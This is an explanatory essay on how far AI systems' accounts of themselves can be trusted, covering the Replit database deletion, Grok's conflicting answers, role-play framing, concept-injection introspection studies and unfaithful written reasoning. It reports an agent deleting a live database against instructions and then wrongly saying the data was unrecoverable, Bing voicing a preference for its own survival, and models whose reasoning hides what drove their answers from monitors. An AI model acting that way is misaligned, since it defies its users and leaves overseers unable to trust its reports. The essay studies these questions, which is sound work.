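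People don't necessarily invent all their explanations. When Rebouillat and colleagues repeated the idea in 2021 with a brain-computer interface, participants' reports reflected both internal evidence about the decision and misleading feedback from outside, and the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Ericsson and Simon had already distinguished reporting information that one was attending to from explaining how it led to a decision. A chess player may accurately report that she was looking at the black queen but be wrong about why she moved her knight. By the same reasoning, Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 is no reason to doubt every report it gives about what it is working on.

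### Asking a chatbot about the system it runs on

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also wrote that the deletion could not be undone. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway and got the data back.

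The agent's answers covered several levels in the same confident tone. It said it had run a destructive command against instructions, which was a claim about its behaviour, and the record of commands confirmed it. Whether the data could be recovered depended on Replit's backup software, and the agent was wrong about that. "Panicked" was a claim about the network's internal state, which nobody examined. A person might write the same word in a confession, and the model would probably have produced something like it whatever had gone on inside.

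A month later, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. When users asked Grok why, it gave several conflicting reasons. The journalist Benj Edwards discussed both incidents in the Ars Technica article "Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes". Asking the same question several times is an easy check, since conflicting answers can't all be right. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a plausible but false explanation.

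Sometimes a chatbot has the relevant information, for example because its developer put the model's name in its instructions or gave it a tool that reads the server's logs. Its answer is then a report about those sources and can be no more reliable than they are. The logs, or an attempt to restore the data, are better evidence about the database than anything the agent writes.

### The character and the network

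A chatbot's "I" is also ambiguous. In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a dialogue system is best described as playing a character. The network produces text that the character might produce, and a statement true of the character may be false of the network.

One case Shanahan and colleagues discuss is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They point out that the training text is full of stories about computers that fight to stay switched on, so the sentence is what one would expect from a network playing that part, even though it looks like a report of the network's own instinct for self-preservation. They didn't find this entirely reassuring, because an agent that can send emails or move money could do as much harm playing a character who wants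 to survive as it could if it wanted to survive itself.

Their example is the game of Twenty Questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers every question with that object in mind. A language model can generate the claim that it is thinking of an object, and answer each question consistently, before any object has been fixed. The user can test for this by returning the conversation to the point just before the reveal and asking for the answer again. If the answer is a mouse one time and a teaspoon the next, and both fit all the earlier answers, then the network had not fixed on an object, even though the character it was playing had one in mind.

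Getting the same answer every time would be harder to interpret, because the earlier replies might leave only one likely object. But networks sometimes settle on a word in advance. Before Claude began the line that rhymed with "grab it", the rhyming word was already affecting its activations. So "the model had something in mind" can be true of the network, but finding out when requires an experiment.

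Developers have since trained their models to play one character, the helpful assistant, in nearly all conversations, and a character this stable is less obviously only a performance. In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers asks what "you" refers to when a user addresses a language model. The candidates include the trained model, which may be in use in a million conversations at once, the hardware that runs it, and the thread of a single conversation. These can have different properties. For example, a thread may contain the user's name while the model's weights do not.

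The "toxic persona" latent also suggests that a character can have a partial counterpart inside the network. But even though some of the character's habits have counterparts, its beliefs and plans may not.

### Reports that do depend on internal states

Some of what models write about themselves does depend on what is happening inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a report as introspective:

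- The report is accurate.
- It would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so is accurate but fails this condition.
- The influence runs inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
- The model registers the state before reporting it. If someone strengthens its tendency to write "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything beforehand.

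Lindsey put the state into the model himself so that he would know the right answer in advance, a method he calls concept injection. He recorded a model's activation on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activation on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

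At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. On 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Its "yes" is therefore much more informative than its "no". If a model receives injections on half its trials, detects a fifth of them and raises no false alarms, a "no" still leaves a 44% chance that something was injected.

The same injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", which suggests that they had not simply made it more inclined to say yes. The model also did not seem to be claiming a detection just to get a chance to talk about bread, because it still succeeded 18% of the time when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

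The reports also contained details that the experiment could not check. When "constellations" was injected, the model added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, similar to the one with the exchanged photographs, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the "bread" direction into the activations from before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended and gave a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which Lindsey had falsified, and not only on how well the word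 fitted the conversation.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Later studies separate detecting an injection from naming it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Such a report combines a true statement about the internal state with a guess, and readers can't tell from the wording which part is which.

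Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 detects an injected concept. Soon after the injection, some features respond to the disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "no". The responding features differ from one concept to another, but they act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers. Detection is more complicated than a single direction that makes the model say "yes", and in some cases injecting either of two opposite directions led to a detection.

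The model's denials were less trustworthy than its detections. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it made no false claims, but at a moderate injection strength it detected only 10.8% of injections. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction that normally leads the model to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8%, with false alarms on 7.3% of control trials. Many of the denials seem to have come from a learned habit of disclaiming thoughts rather than a lack of information.

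The reports also depended on the role Gemma was playing, and were most reliable when it answered as the assistant, its usual role. When the prompt asked for a story in which an AI describes its internal state, the model made up detections. A fictional character's report about its own processing is still fiction, even if the network producing it can sometimes detect a real disturbance.

A model can detect a disturbance without recognizing it as internal. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to their input. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that handle both images and text sometimes reported that a concept injected into the model was visible in the picture. The injected state affected the report, as Lindsey's second condition requires, but the report was about the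 picture rather than the model's internal state.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models whether an intervention had occurred and, if so, where in the text. It identified one component that influences whether the model reports an intervention and another that influences which position it names. Turning off the first component gave evidence against the idea that the model translates the disturbance directly into a position.

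Some philosophers and linguists want a stricter standard, under which a model must know something about itself that an outside observer with the same information could not work out. Binder and colleagues found support for such privileged access when a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage for grammar, where models' statements about which sentences are grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than those of similar models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a model introspects when it infers its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The setting causes the report, but through text that anyone can read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews such studies and calls the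 evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a self-report, but the model also uses it, since each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Similarly, when a person does long multiplication on paper, the partial products describe her calculation, and she also needs them to finish it.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models began to favour the first option on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in prompts and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of these cases,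 and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Because the reasoning is text, researchers can edit it without examining the network's internals. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the answer often stayed the same. In those cases the answer probably didn't depend on the written steps. However, a model may notice an inserted mistake and correct it without saying so. An unchanged answer then shows that the model didn't rely on the altered sentence, but it may still have relied on the rest.

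A model's answer depends more on its written reasoning when the task is too hard to do without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. When a problem forced models to write out intermediate steps, they struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the text. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting a complicated plan than for detecting a bias that requires no intermediate steps.

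Written reasoning describes only part of a model's computation, even when the model clearly uses it. Suppose Haiku adds up a bill and writes "36 + 59 = 95, and 95 + 20 = 115". If changing the 95 to 85 changes the total to 105, the model is using the written 95 to calculate the total. But the text gives only the result of each step, not how the network internally computed 95 from 36 and 59. An explanation such as "I carried the 1" can be false even if the 95 is correct and the model uses it in the next step.

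### Finding the level of a claim

The statement "The chatbot refused because it recognized that the request was dangerous" combines descriptions at different levels. "Refused" describes behaviour, "recognized" ascribes an internal state, and "because" connects the two.

The next step is to check the level at which the evidence was gathered. A copy of the conversation supports saying that the chatbot refused, but it may not support saying that the language model refused, since a separate filter may have written the refusal. If the chatbot explained itself in those words, the explanation is also evidence about behaviour. An active feature labelled "dangerous request" is evidence from inside the network, but the label may have been based on texts that merely mention danger.

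The last step is to check what connects the evidence to the claim. Server logs can show whether the filter or the network produced the refusal. If it was the network, a researcher can suppress the feature and see whether the refusal goes away, and whether suppressing a random direction of the same size has the same effect. If the chatbot still refuses with the feature suppressed, it may have recognized the danger in some other way, but this feature is no longer evidence that it refused because it recognized the danger.
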